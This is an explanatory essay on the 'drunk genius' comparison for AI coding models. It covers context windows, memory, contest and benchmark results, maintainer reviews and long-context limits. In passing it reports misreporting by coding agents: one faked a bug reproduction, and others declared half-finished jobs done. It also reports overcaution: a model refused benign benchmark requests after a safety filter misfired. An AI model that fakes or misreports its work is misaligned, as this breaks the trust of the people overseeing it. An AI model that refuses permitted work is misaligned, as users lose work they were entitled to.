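# The "Drunk Genius" Comparison for AI Coding: Skill on Single Tasks, Memory over Long Work, and Human Supervision

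## What does the "drunk genius" comparison claim?

The "drunk genius" comparison is an informal description of the language models that people use to write software. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and produces its output one small piece at a time. Programmers who make the comparison mean that a model writes better code than most engineers on short jobs but cannot keep track of many ideas over long ones, so a human has to supervise it and check its work. The phrase has no known author. Programmers have made similar comparisons since at least 2023, and the models have changed a great deal since then.

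Suppose a programmer builds an online shop with a model. In the first hour, they agree to store every price as a whole number of cents, because computers handle decimal fractions inexactly. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 19.99 times 100 is slightly less than 1,999, so a program that drops the fraction records 1,998. In the tenth hour, the programmer asks for a refund feature. The model quickly writes clean code for it, but the code stores refunds as decimal dollars, despite the earlier agreement.

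### The comparison as an argument

Written out as an argument, the comparison has four premises:

1. On a single task, the model writes better code than most engineers.
2. Over long work, it loses track of ideas that it still needs.
3. These lapses do harm, and the system does not catch them itself.
4. A human can catch them.

The conclusion is that humans must supervise, which means setting the task, steering the work, or checking the result before anyone uses it.

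Each premise can be false even if the others are true. The model might write excellent code for a shop, which has thousands of public examples, but poor code for a program unlike anything on the internet. It might keep to the rule about cents for all ten hours. It might break the rule in a project where an automatic test rejects any price with a decimal point, so the lapse wastes only a few seconds. The human might forget the rule too, and approve the refund code because it looks tidy.

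The claim about skill explains why anyone would put up with the arrangement, but the conclusion does not depend on it. The need for a supervisor follows only from the lapses, the harm and the human's ability to spot them. Refuting a premise would not show that supervision is unnecessary, since a model with flawless recall could still build the wrong shop. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a real case in which an agent faked the reproduction of a bug and a person caught it by checking by hand. The human stopped harm that the system had missed, but a better memory would not obviously have prevented the lapse.

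### How a coding agent works

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model draws on its weights and its context window. The weights are numbers set during training, and they carry general knowledge of programming. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, up to a fixed number of tokens. The weights normally stay the same while the model works, so it can get information specific to the shop, such as the rule about cents, only through the context window.

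In March 2023 the programmer Steve Yegge, in *Cheating is All You Need*, called the context window a "cheat sheet" and compared it to taking an index card into an exam in place of the textbook. Windows then held between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, or at most about 100,000 characters. They have since grown many times larger, but many things still have to share the space. A diagram in IT Revolution's *VIBE CODING Audio Supplement* (2025) divides the window among the user's rules and first request, code from the project, documents and images, earlier turns of the conversation, and room for the reply.

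A coding agent is a language model running in a loop with tools that let it read files, edit code and run programs. The ordinary software around the model is the harness, which runs the loop, supplies the tools and decides what enters the context window. For the refund feature, the loop could go like this:

- The harness sends the model the request, along with any standing instructions and the conversation so far.
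- The model asks to read the file that handles payments. The harness opens the file and adds its text to the context.
- The model writes the new code, and the harness saves it.
- The model asks to run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the output to the context.
- The model inspects the output, finds one failure and changes a line, and the tests run again.

The loop continues until the agent gets stuck or reaches what the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, in June 2025, called a loosely defined "done" state. A session is one continuous run of this kind, from the first instruction until the context is empty again.

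The model doesn't retain anything from one step to the next on its own. The harness, which is the software around the model, supplies the text each time, and a rule it leaves out has no effect on what the model writes. So when a programmer complains that the model forgot something, the fault may lie in the harness. Tomassetti, in *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler*, writes that two commercial tools can use comparable models and produce very different results because one gives its model better context and checks the outcome better. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks, reports the same pattern in research, where the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. The word "genius" in the comparison therefore describes the model alone, while "drunk" describes the model and the harness together.

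### Four things called "memory"

The premise about losing track is vague as it stands, because programmers use "memory" for at least four different things.

The narrowest is what the model can use at once. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, compared the contents of the context window to working memory in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He compared the knowledge in the weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago. A model asked about a book from training alone, he said, gets the story roughly right, but it does much better with the full chapter in its context window. By this account, the rule about cents is available to the model as long as its text is in the window. The model may not apply thirty such rules as dependably as one, however, since text can be in the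 window without affecting the output.

A model can also lose information within a session. Ten hours of files, edits and test results may not fit in the context window. When space runs short, the harness commonly replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. The rule about cents then stays in the window only if the summary includes it.

Memory between sessions depends on another mechanism. If the programmer stops for the night and opens a new session in the morning, the conversation in which they agreed the rule is gone. The rule carries over only if someone wrote it down where the harness or the agent will look. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can have a very long context window and still start every session with no memory of earlier ones. They also distinguish window size and memory between sessions from the length of the task, since an agent can get through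 a long task with a small window if the harness keeps summarising.

Coherence, the last of the four, means that an agent's actions stay consistent with one goal and plan, and with its own earlier decisions. It describes behaviour rather than stored information, so an agent can have the rule about cents in its window and still write decimal dollars. It can also lose the rule and still get the refunds right by following the pattern in the neighbouring functions, which all use cents.

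Incoherence in code is often easier to see across a whole project than in any one file. Willison quoted a developer named Alberto, who found two files in the same directory that did nearly the same job under different method names, and a single configuration file that different parts of the program read in different ways. It looked to him as if ten fairly junior developers had worked in a locked room without seeing each other's code. Dave, in *Some thoughts on LLM coding*, makes the general complaint that such code is "locally coherent" but not coherent at the higher levels of a design. It is unclear from either account which kind of memory failed. Alberto's agents may have lost the earlier decisions, never had them in their context window, or ignored them, and each problem would need a different fix.

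### Similar comparisons

Yegge's essay also contains an early relative of the drunk genius. A model without access to one's own code, he wrote, is like a Harvard computer science graduate who "took a magic mushroom about 4 hours ago", so that the effect has mostly worn off. He did not conclude that models need a special kind of minder. Programmers cannot trust code from any source, he argued, their own included, which is why the profession has reviewers and tests. His remedy for the model's vagueness was to fill the context window with the right material by means of a search engine. (His employer, Sourcegraph, sold one.)

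Other writers drew the same contrast between brilliance and incapacity without mentioning drunkenness. In the GPT-4 period, the programmer who blogs as antirez wrote of "stupid savants who know a lot of things". In June 2025, Karpathy compared language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories and their intelligence but can't form lasting new memories. In December 2025, a writer named Dearborn described a brilliant mind with poor executive function, psychologists' term for the abilities that help a person stick to a plan.

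The most common comparison is probably with an eager junior developer who is fast but short on judgement. canro91 (2025), in *AI Is More Like a Sloppy Junior Coder With Bad Memory*, considered this too kind and compared AI to a lazy, stubborn junior who "suddenly needs to be taught again". canro91 admitted to not having tried the tools much.

These diagnoses lead to different predictions about the refund feature. If the agent is an amnesiac, putting the rule about cents in a note that it always reads should fix the problem. If the problem is executive function, the agent will sometimes store dollars even with the note in front of it. If the agent is like a junior developer, it does not yet see why the rule matters and should improve with explanation, although a human junior, unlike the agent, retains the lesson. Drunkenness suggests a temporary impairment that lowers the quality of everything,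 which makes it the least specific diagnosis and the hardest to act on. Tomassetti's comparison treats the agent as an unreliable compiler rather than a mind, so the programmer cannot count on it to translate an instruction correctly and builds checks around it.

In a recent essay, *Chasing the Karpathy Peak (and Falling Off Slop Cliff)*, Jiralerspong (2026) presents the human as the drunk one. The essay adapts the "Ballmer Peak", a joke from the web comic xkcd in which a precise dose of alcohol gives a programmer superhuman skill, and replaces the alcohol with AI assistance. Productivity rises as the programmer delegates more, then drops sharply, leaving the programmer at the bottom with spiral eyes. The essay is a confession and a joke, with no data behind the curve, but it challenges the assumption that the supervisor is sober.

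### Karpathy's change of view

Karpathy supplied several of these comparisons and later partly withdrew the complaint behind them. In the October 2025 interview he proposed judging an agent as one would an employee or an intern, and said that by this standard agents "just don't work". One reason he gave was memory: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." He expected the remaining problems to take about a decade to fix. He had also found agents unhelpful on nanochat, his small project for training language models. In remarks that Willison collected, he said the models kept misreading his unusual code because they had too much memory of the typical ways of doing things on the internet.

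Andrej Karpathy wrote about 80 percent of his code by hand in November 2025, but by January 2026 he left about 80 percent to agents, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. *LLM Coding Notes* quotes him as saying that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence around December 2025". He still advised anyone with code that matters to watch the models "like a hawk". Their mistakes were now conceptual, like those of "a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev". They made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, did not ask for clarification, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

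In his best-known statement on the subject, from February, he said that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and that the newer models had much better quality, "long-term coherence and tenacity" (Willison, 2026). He added that there were "a number of asterisks". In March he said that he had hardly typed a line of code since December, which Ma (2026) reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*. When an agent failed, he now tended to suspect his own instructions or the memory tool he had given it. In the transcript in Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, he also describes agents' default memory as just compaction when the context runs out. So the improvement he reports is in coherence, and it came without much change in what an agent retains between sessions.

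He still found the models uneven, but he now described the weakness differently. On the same podcast, *No Priors*, he said he felt he was talking to "an extremely brilliant PhD student" and a 10-year-old at once. His example of the child was that the best models keep telling the same joke about atoms. In April he contrasted a voice assistant that fumbles simple questions with a coding agent that works for an hour to "coherently restructure an entire code base". He explained the difference by saying that a program can check code automatically, which makes it easy to train on, and that businesses pay for it. On this view, the models' skill varies by subject rather than declining over a long task.

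This is one very skilled user's account of his own work, without measurements. Other programmers date the change to nearly the same time. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, dates it to November 2025, when the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 took models and their harnesses from "often make mistakes" to reliable enough for daily use. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, agrees on the month but quotes Willison, so his account is not fully independent. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) explains the gap between November and December. The models came out in November, and many programmers spent the December holidays trying them.

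Willison, like Karpathy, changed his mind. In June 2025 he wrote that the skilled person who reviews an agent's work "almost always" finds it unsatisfactory, and that without this person the agent "may as well not exist". He later wrote that Opus 4.5's default result was generally right. He sees another jump in June and July 2026, with the Claude Fable class of models.

However, a July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues still describes models that fit the "drunk genius" comparison. These models solve in one step problems that would recently have counted as research, but over hours of work they lose track of an earlier decision or report that a half-finished job is done. The survey covers papers from 2024 onwards, so some of the failures behind this description come from models older than the ones that changed Karpathy's mind.

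## Do language models write better code than most engineers?

Engineers may call code "better" because it is correct, fast, secure or easy to read, and code can have some of these qualities without the others. The refund feature for the online shop might run quickly, read well and pass its tests, yet still be wrong for a shop that counts in cents. People who maintain established projects apply a stricter standard. They consider whether they would merge the change, which means accepting it into the project and looking after it afterwards.

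"Most engineers" is also vague. Researchers have compared models with contest winners, with timed contractors, and with the standards of maintainers, who decide what goes into a project. Few working engineers win contests or maintain famous software. Researchers mainly use the contractors' times to measure how long a job an agent can finish, which is a separate question from whether it writes better code.

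### Programming contests

The strongest evidence that language models write better code than most engineers comes from contests. At the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer and have five hours to solve a set of programming problems. In 2025 OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to AiNews' *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*. OpenAI's system had the same problem sheet and time limit as the students, and an official judge evaluated its programs.

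The system was a group of general reasoning models that OpenAI had not trained specifically for the contest. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that an experimental model solved the hardest problem, which no human team solved, after nine submissions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which would have placed it second among the university teams, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

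The lead has grown since. At the 2026 finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest series, OpenAI's system faced 12 of the world's best competitive programmers. It solved all five algorithm problems, including two that none of the 12 could solve, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*. The day before, it had also won a contest in which programs compete for the highest score on a problem with no known perfect answer. Psyho, a well-known competitor, guessed that humans would need at least a few more days to match its score. The organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards.

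A language model also beat the best human score on that summer's International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a specialised version of Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 problems under the contestants' time and submission limits. The best human scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12.

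On contest problems, saying that language models beat most engineers understates their skill. They now beat the human finalists, who would easily beat most engineers. But contest problems are unusually tidy. The problem statement contains everything contestants need to know, so they never have to discover details such as a shop's code storing prices in cents. The finished program is also short, and nobody has to maintain it afterwards.

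### Why these skills improved first

Karpathy attributes the models' skill at code to automatic checking by programs, an explanation that fits contests especially well. Checking matters because AI companies train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the scoring program can run tests millions of times without a person reading anything.

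Automatic checks also help when a trained model is solving problems. Ginsburg tested a smaller Nemotron model on the 2025 Olympiad problems, and it scored 130 points. Further training on 22,000 selected problems raised the score to 291. A procedure that generated, evaluated and refined varied solutions then raised it to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. This procedure added slightly more points than the further training had.

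*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, examines several years of results on four measures of AI capability. Progress on three of them, concentrated in programming and mathematics, sped up when reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem in text before they answer, and their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which comes from a benchmark that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI notes that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this setup.

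This evidence is only suggestive. Reasoning models brought several changes at once, including more computing power per answer, and Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for the fourth measure. But if the explanation is right, models should be weaker at the qualities that tests don't measure, and real projects require many of those qualities.

### Tasks from real projects

Researchers study such work with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. For the SWE-bench family, they take an old change to a software project, give the agent the project as it stood before the change, and ask for the same fix or feature. The agent succeeds if its code passes tests it cannot see. On SWE-bench Pro, one of these benchmarks, the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

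OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark. Some tests rejected correct code because they required details missing from the instructions, while others checked too little and accepted incomplete code. A model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score about 70%, so a score of 80.3% must include passes on broken tasks. Still, broken tasks can account for at most 30 of the 57 points gained, and the rest is a large improvement over eight months.

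Results depend heavily on which project the tasks come from. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) published results in September on 21 tasks for Rails, a popular framework for building websites. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%), with a median time of 5.4 minutes. The same model's success rate was only 38.8% in *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), published the same month by Specific Labs, a start-up. Specific Labs licensed code from private companies and set tasks such as getting billing right, calculating taxes and migrating customers. The code is not on the public internet, and each company has its own rules.

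The 38.8% is a rough figure because it comes from only ten tasks. The private tasks may also be harder for other reasons, so the gap between the two results does not show how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar code. Still, the gap suggests that it is risky to judge a model by its performance on the kind of project that fills its training data.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

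METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, looked at the code itself as well as the test results. On 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, METR (2025) found that agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood, because it lacked adequate tests, broke formatting rules or was of poor general quality. METR's own staff made those judgments. For a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked maintainers to judge the code.

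Four maintainers from three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by five models. Nearly all of these changes had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark in the same family. METR mixed in 47 changes that humans had written and the projects had merged years before. The maintainers did not know which changes came from humans and which from models. They said whether they would accept each change and, if not, gave the main reason.

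The human changes were used to check how consistent the reviewers were. A perfectly consistent reviewer would have accepted all of them again, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, the models' acceptance rates were on average about 24 percentage points below their test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

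Some of the rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke a different part of the program, and some did not fix the reported problem, although every test passed. The newer models failed in milder ways. The acceptance rate barely changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many failures were now due only to poor code quality rather than failed tests. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the improvement was mostly in code quality.

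METR did not read this as a limit on what models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer's comments, and METR thought better instructions would probably remove many of the problems. Other conditions made the test easier for the agents. The maintainers ignored missing tests, and the tasks were small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average.

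Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has since built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would require of a change. Some requirements are "blockers", which would stop a merge, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. A change that passes them all gets a weighted score that also counts qualities such as style and readability.

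One of their tasks shows how working code can fail. The agent has to write a function called LOG_WARNING, which prints warnings to a certain output, and use it for every warning in the program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, though in an ordinary review one comment would probably have fixed it.

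When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the highest score on its 100 hardest tasks, 34.3%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in late October, has larger tasks and more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The share of changes that a maintainer would merge is at least as high as the score and could be well above it, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style.

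Cognition attributes much of the shortfall to unstated requirements. For example, a bug report may mention one part of a program when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, and a thorough engineer fixes both. The shop's rule about cents would be such a requirement if it were visible only in the surrounding code. The benchmark has weaknesses as evidence, since Cognition sells a coding agent and keeps the tasks private. Privacy stops models from training on the tasks, but it also prevents most outsiders from checking the scoring. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an entry in a public directory of benchmarks, is labelled "Not enough info".

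### The tests that models write

A programmer with no maintainer to consult may rely on tests, and may ask the model to write those too. Luu reports that when a model is simply told to write tests, everyone he has talked to who cares about testing rates the results somewhere between worthless and marginally useful. Em Chu, a compiler engineer he quotes, describes the models' standard as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". In Chu's experience, models are especially bad at the hostile "what if I do this" thinking that finds bugs.

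In the online shop, a test that refunds exactly $20 passes whether the code works in cents or in dollars, because 20 times 100 comes out exactly. A refund of $19.99 can expose the mistake. Luu prefers fuzzing, in which a program generates many random inputs and looks for failures. A fuzzer trying thousands of random prices would soon include one like $19.99.

Models can also write fuzzers, and Luu found that on most projects these uncover real and often serious bugs within minutes. But as of June 2026, the fuzzers missed basic things that he would expect even a person's hastily written fuzzer to cover. The models chose poor ways to vary the inputs and did not sensibly combine the conditions that together cause a bug. They could do these things properly with good instructions, but the user had to know what to ask for.

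Other programmers rave about the tests that models write. Luu looked into the disagreement and found that these enthusiasts had previously done almost no testing, so even weak tests were a big improvement for them. His own standard is unusually high because he spent a decade at Centaur, a chip designer that employed about as many test engineers as logic designers and shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Both sides may well be right, since a model's tests can be better than those many engineers write and still much worse than a specialist's.

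When Luu asked why models are so bad at testing code, people told him that models get their skills from training environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks that companies build or buy. Good environments for teaching testing may be scarce. FrontierCode includes a check that could be part of one. It runs the agent's new tests on the original, broken code and requires them to fail, which weeds out tests that pass whether or not the code works. It is harder to score a test on its ability to find bugs that nobody knows about yet.

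### Old models, bad luck and human mistakes

Defenders of the models often reply that critics have used the wrong ones. In April 2026, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy described two groups who talk past each other: people who judge AI by free or outdated versions, and professionals who use the newest models in capable harnesses. This is a fair objection to METR's study, whose newest model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, predates the improvement that programmers noticed in November 2025. It is much weaker against FrontierCode 2.0, which includes recent leading models, or against Luu, who used GPT-5.5 heavily.

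The choice of model matters a great deal on hard tasks. On FrontierCode 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Kimi K3 scored 44.2%. On the harder version 2.0, they scored 45.5% and 17.7%. Programmers who use different models for difficult work could therefore reasonably disagree about what AI can do.

They could also disagree while using the same model. Luu ran an experiment many times in which he asked GPT models to make a piece of code run faster. The typical variation between runs of GPT-5.5 was larger than the gap between the average results of the best and worst GPT setups he tried, so one very good or bad session is poor evidence. None of the setups sped the code up much on average. Luu expected a person working by hand to do far better, though he did not test this.

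Human code is a weaker benchmark than critics sometimes assume. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged. When Cognition prepared FrontierCode 2.0, its reviewers often found subtle errors in the solutions that projects had accepted. In 80% of the tasks, the final reference solution differs from the accepted one. An agent also found a security hole in one accepted solution, and Cognition reported it to the maintainer.

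In *Coding is NOT solved*, the engineer Alex Ewerlöf (2026) objects to the emphasis on writing code, arguing that maintenance, reliability, security and scaling make up most of the cost of software. He accepts code that nobody has read for personal tools, prototypes and throwaway automation, where a failure does little harm. In finance, healthcare or aviation, he wants someone to understand the code and answer for it. He says that parts of the essay are opinion. His argument doesn't refute the premise about single tasks, but it makes the premise less important, because a change that works today may be expensive to maintain. How well code holds up under repeated changes needs separate evidence.

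### Which version of the premise holds

The best language models write better code than nearly all engineers on small, fully specified problems that a computer can check, since they now beat the best human contestants at these. A weaker claim holds for single changes to real projects. The best models often produce working code within minutes, but much of it falls short of what a demanding maintainer would accept. It is unclear whether most engineers would do better, because METR and Cognition judged the models by maintainers' standards, which an average engineer new to scikit-learn might also fail to meet. The models' advantage does not extend to open-ended work in general. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

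The failures on single tasks also complicate the "drunk" half of the comparison, because forgetting during a long session can't explain them. METR's and Cognition's agents started fresh on one task, with the project's code available, and still ignored its conventions or missed requirements that the code implied. A model that stores refunds as dollars in the tenth hour of work might have made the same mistake in the first hour, though a programmer would naturally blame its memory.

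## How many ideas can a model use at once?

A model may break the rule about cents even when the rule is in its context window, because it cannot use everything in the window at once.

Context windows are now very large. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) compares them with books. *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens long, which fits in GPT-5.6 Sol's window of 1.05 million. No engineer could quote freely from a text that long after one reading, but the best models can. Quoting requires only one passage, whereas to get the refund code right, a model may need to use the rule about cents, the function that charges the card and the bank's limit on partial refunds together.

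### How attention works

Attention is the part of a language model that carries information from one place in the text to another. Suppose the model is about to write the line that stores a refund. In simplified form, attention then works like this:

1. From the current token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query. It represents, roughly, the kind of information that would help here, such as how this program stores money.
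2. Every token in the text so far has a list of its own, called a key, which represents the kind of information found there.
3. The model multiplies the query and each key together, number by number, and adds up the results. The total is that token's score, and it is high when query and key match.
4. The model raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of them all. This turns the scores into weights that add up to exactly 1.
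5. Each token also has a third list, the value, which holds the information to pass on. The model multiplies each value by its token's weight and adds them together.

The weights add up to 1, so more weight on some tokens leaves less for the others. Suppose one token from the rule about cents scores 10 and every other token scores 0. *e*¹⁰ is about 22,026, and *e*⁰ is 1. With 10,000 other tokens, the relevant one gets 22,026 / (22,026 + 10,000), or about 69% of the weight. With a million other tokens, it still scores 10 but gets only 22,026 / (22,026 + 1,000,000), or about 2%.

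Real models have several defences against dilution. Training can sharpen the scores, and a small increase has a large effect because the weights grow exponentially. Raising the score from 10 to 14.6 would restore the 69% among a million tokens. A model also runs many attention calculations side by side, called heads, so one head can pick up rules about money while another matches brackets. It also has many layers, each working on what the earlier ones have gathered. In some models, many of the layers cover only part of the text. Gemma 4 31B, for example, mixes layers that cover only the nearest 1,024 tokens with layers that cover everything.

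The arithmetic therefore shows how long text could cause trouble, but not how much it causes in a particular model. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) gives some evidence that the trouble is real. Performance dropped on long inputs even when all the relevant evidence came right before the question and nothing else in the text was distracting. Having the model recite the evidence before solving the problem helped a little, by up to 4% for GPT-4o on one benchmark. Dilution would explain the drop, but so might a shortage of very long texts in training.

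### Finding one fact

The standard test of long contexts is the "needle in a haystack", in which researchers hide one sentence in a long text and ask the model about it. The best-known early result is "lost in the middle", from 2023. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) recounts that Liu and colleagues found models did best when the needed item was at the very beginning or end of the input and noticeably worse when it was in the middle. The phrase describes old models, though programmers still repeat it. In 2025, researchers tested needles at 11 positions and found no notable difference between the positions.

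That test was one of several in *Context Rot*, which Hong, Troynikov and Huber published in July 2025. Context rot is the fall in a model's performance as its context gets longer, even when the text still fits. The researchers worked at Chroma, a retrieval company. Retrieval means picking out the relevant parts of a large store of text and giving the model only those, so Chroma had an interest in showing that long contexts work badly. The team tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and tried to keep each task equally hard while varying the amount of text.

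In every experiment, performance fell as the input got longer. It fell faster when the needle and the question were worded less similarly. Some tests added distractors, sentences that nearly answer the question. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and a distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the damage grew with input length. Oddly, models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays.

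The most practical experiment used 306 questions about past conversations. Each model answered once with the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did clearly better with the short version. When asked how many days passed between attending a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. The relevant facts were the same in both versions, so the extra text must have caused the failures, though Hong and colleagues did not try to explain how.

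These models are now several generations old. The newest ones are much better at finding things, and for the best of them, finding one passage among a million tokens is close to a solved problem. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test with between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens of text, and 96.3% with up to a million, as Willison reported. In this type of test, a long conversation contains several near-identical requests, such as requests for poems on the same subject, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. The similar requests act as distractors, which makes this harder than the original needle test.

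### Combining many facts

Models still do worse when an answer depends on several facts at once. GraphWalks, another OpenAI benchmark, fills the window with a list of links between the points of a network. In one task, the model must find a point's "parents", meaning every point that links to it, which it can do by searching the list for one name. In another, it must do a breadth-first search, following links outward from a starting point one step at a time, so each step depends on the results of the last. With a million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on parents but 79.4 on breadth-first search, according to Agentpedia, a website that summarised Anthropic's results. Its search score was higher with 256,000 tokens, at 91.1, but length may not be the only reason for the difference, because a longer list also describes a bigger network.

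Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, kept the text length fixed at about 128,000 tokens and changed the question. The text was a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters, and the model had to find five in a row that were in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 97% of the time. When it had to find the longest ordered run, which requires remembering the best candidate so far, it succeeded 23% of the time. Jain and Velingker then returned to the original question and scattered eight decoys through the list, each an ordered run of five with one pair swapped. Opus 4.6's success rate fell to 1%. When the decoys were clustered around the correct run, it rose to 98%.

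The last two results differ only in where the decoys were, so the model could tell a decoy from a correct run when it looked in the right place, but it failed when the candidates were far apart. However, most failures happened because the models reached a 16,000-token limit on their output, including their reasoning. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4's score on the basic task rose from 62% to 92%. A coding agent would also avoid the problem by writing a short program to search the list. The experiment shows what a model can do by reading alone, which matters most for questions that a program can't answer by searching, such as whether two functions make conflicting assumptions.

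Ordinary documents produce much smaller effects. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, collected 6,550 questions about real texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and measured what each answer required. They then estimated how much a model's score changes when one property of a question rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile for that type of task and the other properties stay the same.

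| Property | What it measures | Change in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence scope | Share of the text needed for the answer | −2.14 |
| Context length | Number of tokens in the text | −1.66 |
| Reasoning depth | Longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before | −1.60 |
| Evidence dispersion | Share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence | −1.10 |

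A question about which of two films came out first has a depth of two. The model can look up the two dates independently, but it can compare them only once it has both.

Longer texts lowered scores only modestly in the tests by Qin and colleagues, although they describe performance as degrading "sharply" with length when the evidence is dispersed. Going from a fairly short text to a fairly long one lowered scores by 2.01 points when the evidence was widely scattered and by 1.13 points when it was close together. The difficulties do add up, since questions low on both scope and dispersion scored 3.6 points above the average for their task and model, and questions high on both scored 2.9 points below it. The four models were mostly small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the strongest models may lose less. A programmer whose agent has a design document and a few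 source files in its context window can expect somewhat more mistakes when the relevant lines are far apart, but not a collapse like the one with the scattered decoys.

### Following many instructions

A model that writes code for the shop has to obey the rule about cents along with every other rule of the project. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* with a benchmark called IFScale. Each model had to write a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500 words, and a program counted how many appeared. With 500 words, the best of the 20 models included 68% of them. The strongest models stayed nearly perfect up to about 150 words and then declined, others declined steadily from the start, and the weakest fell quickly to a low level. When the lists were long, most errors were missing words rather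 than words in the wrong form.

Programmers took from this study the rule of thumb that a model can follow 150 to 200 instructions, but it was out of date within a year. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports that when the test was repeated in May 2026, current models still included every word at 500 words. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750. Some failures had causes other than losing track of the words. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some requests, apparently because combinations of words set off a safety filter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its whole output on reasoning and never wrote the report.

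In another test from the same year, GPT-5.5's limit was about six instructions. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models 1 to 12 rules for writing a short text, such as avoiding the letter "e", writing exactly three paragraphs or using no word longer than eight letters. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven rules it obeyed all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

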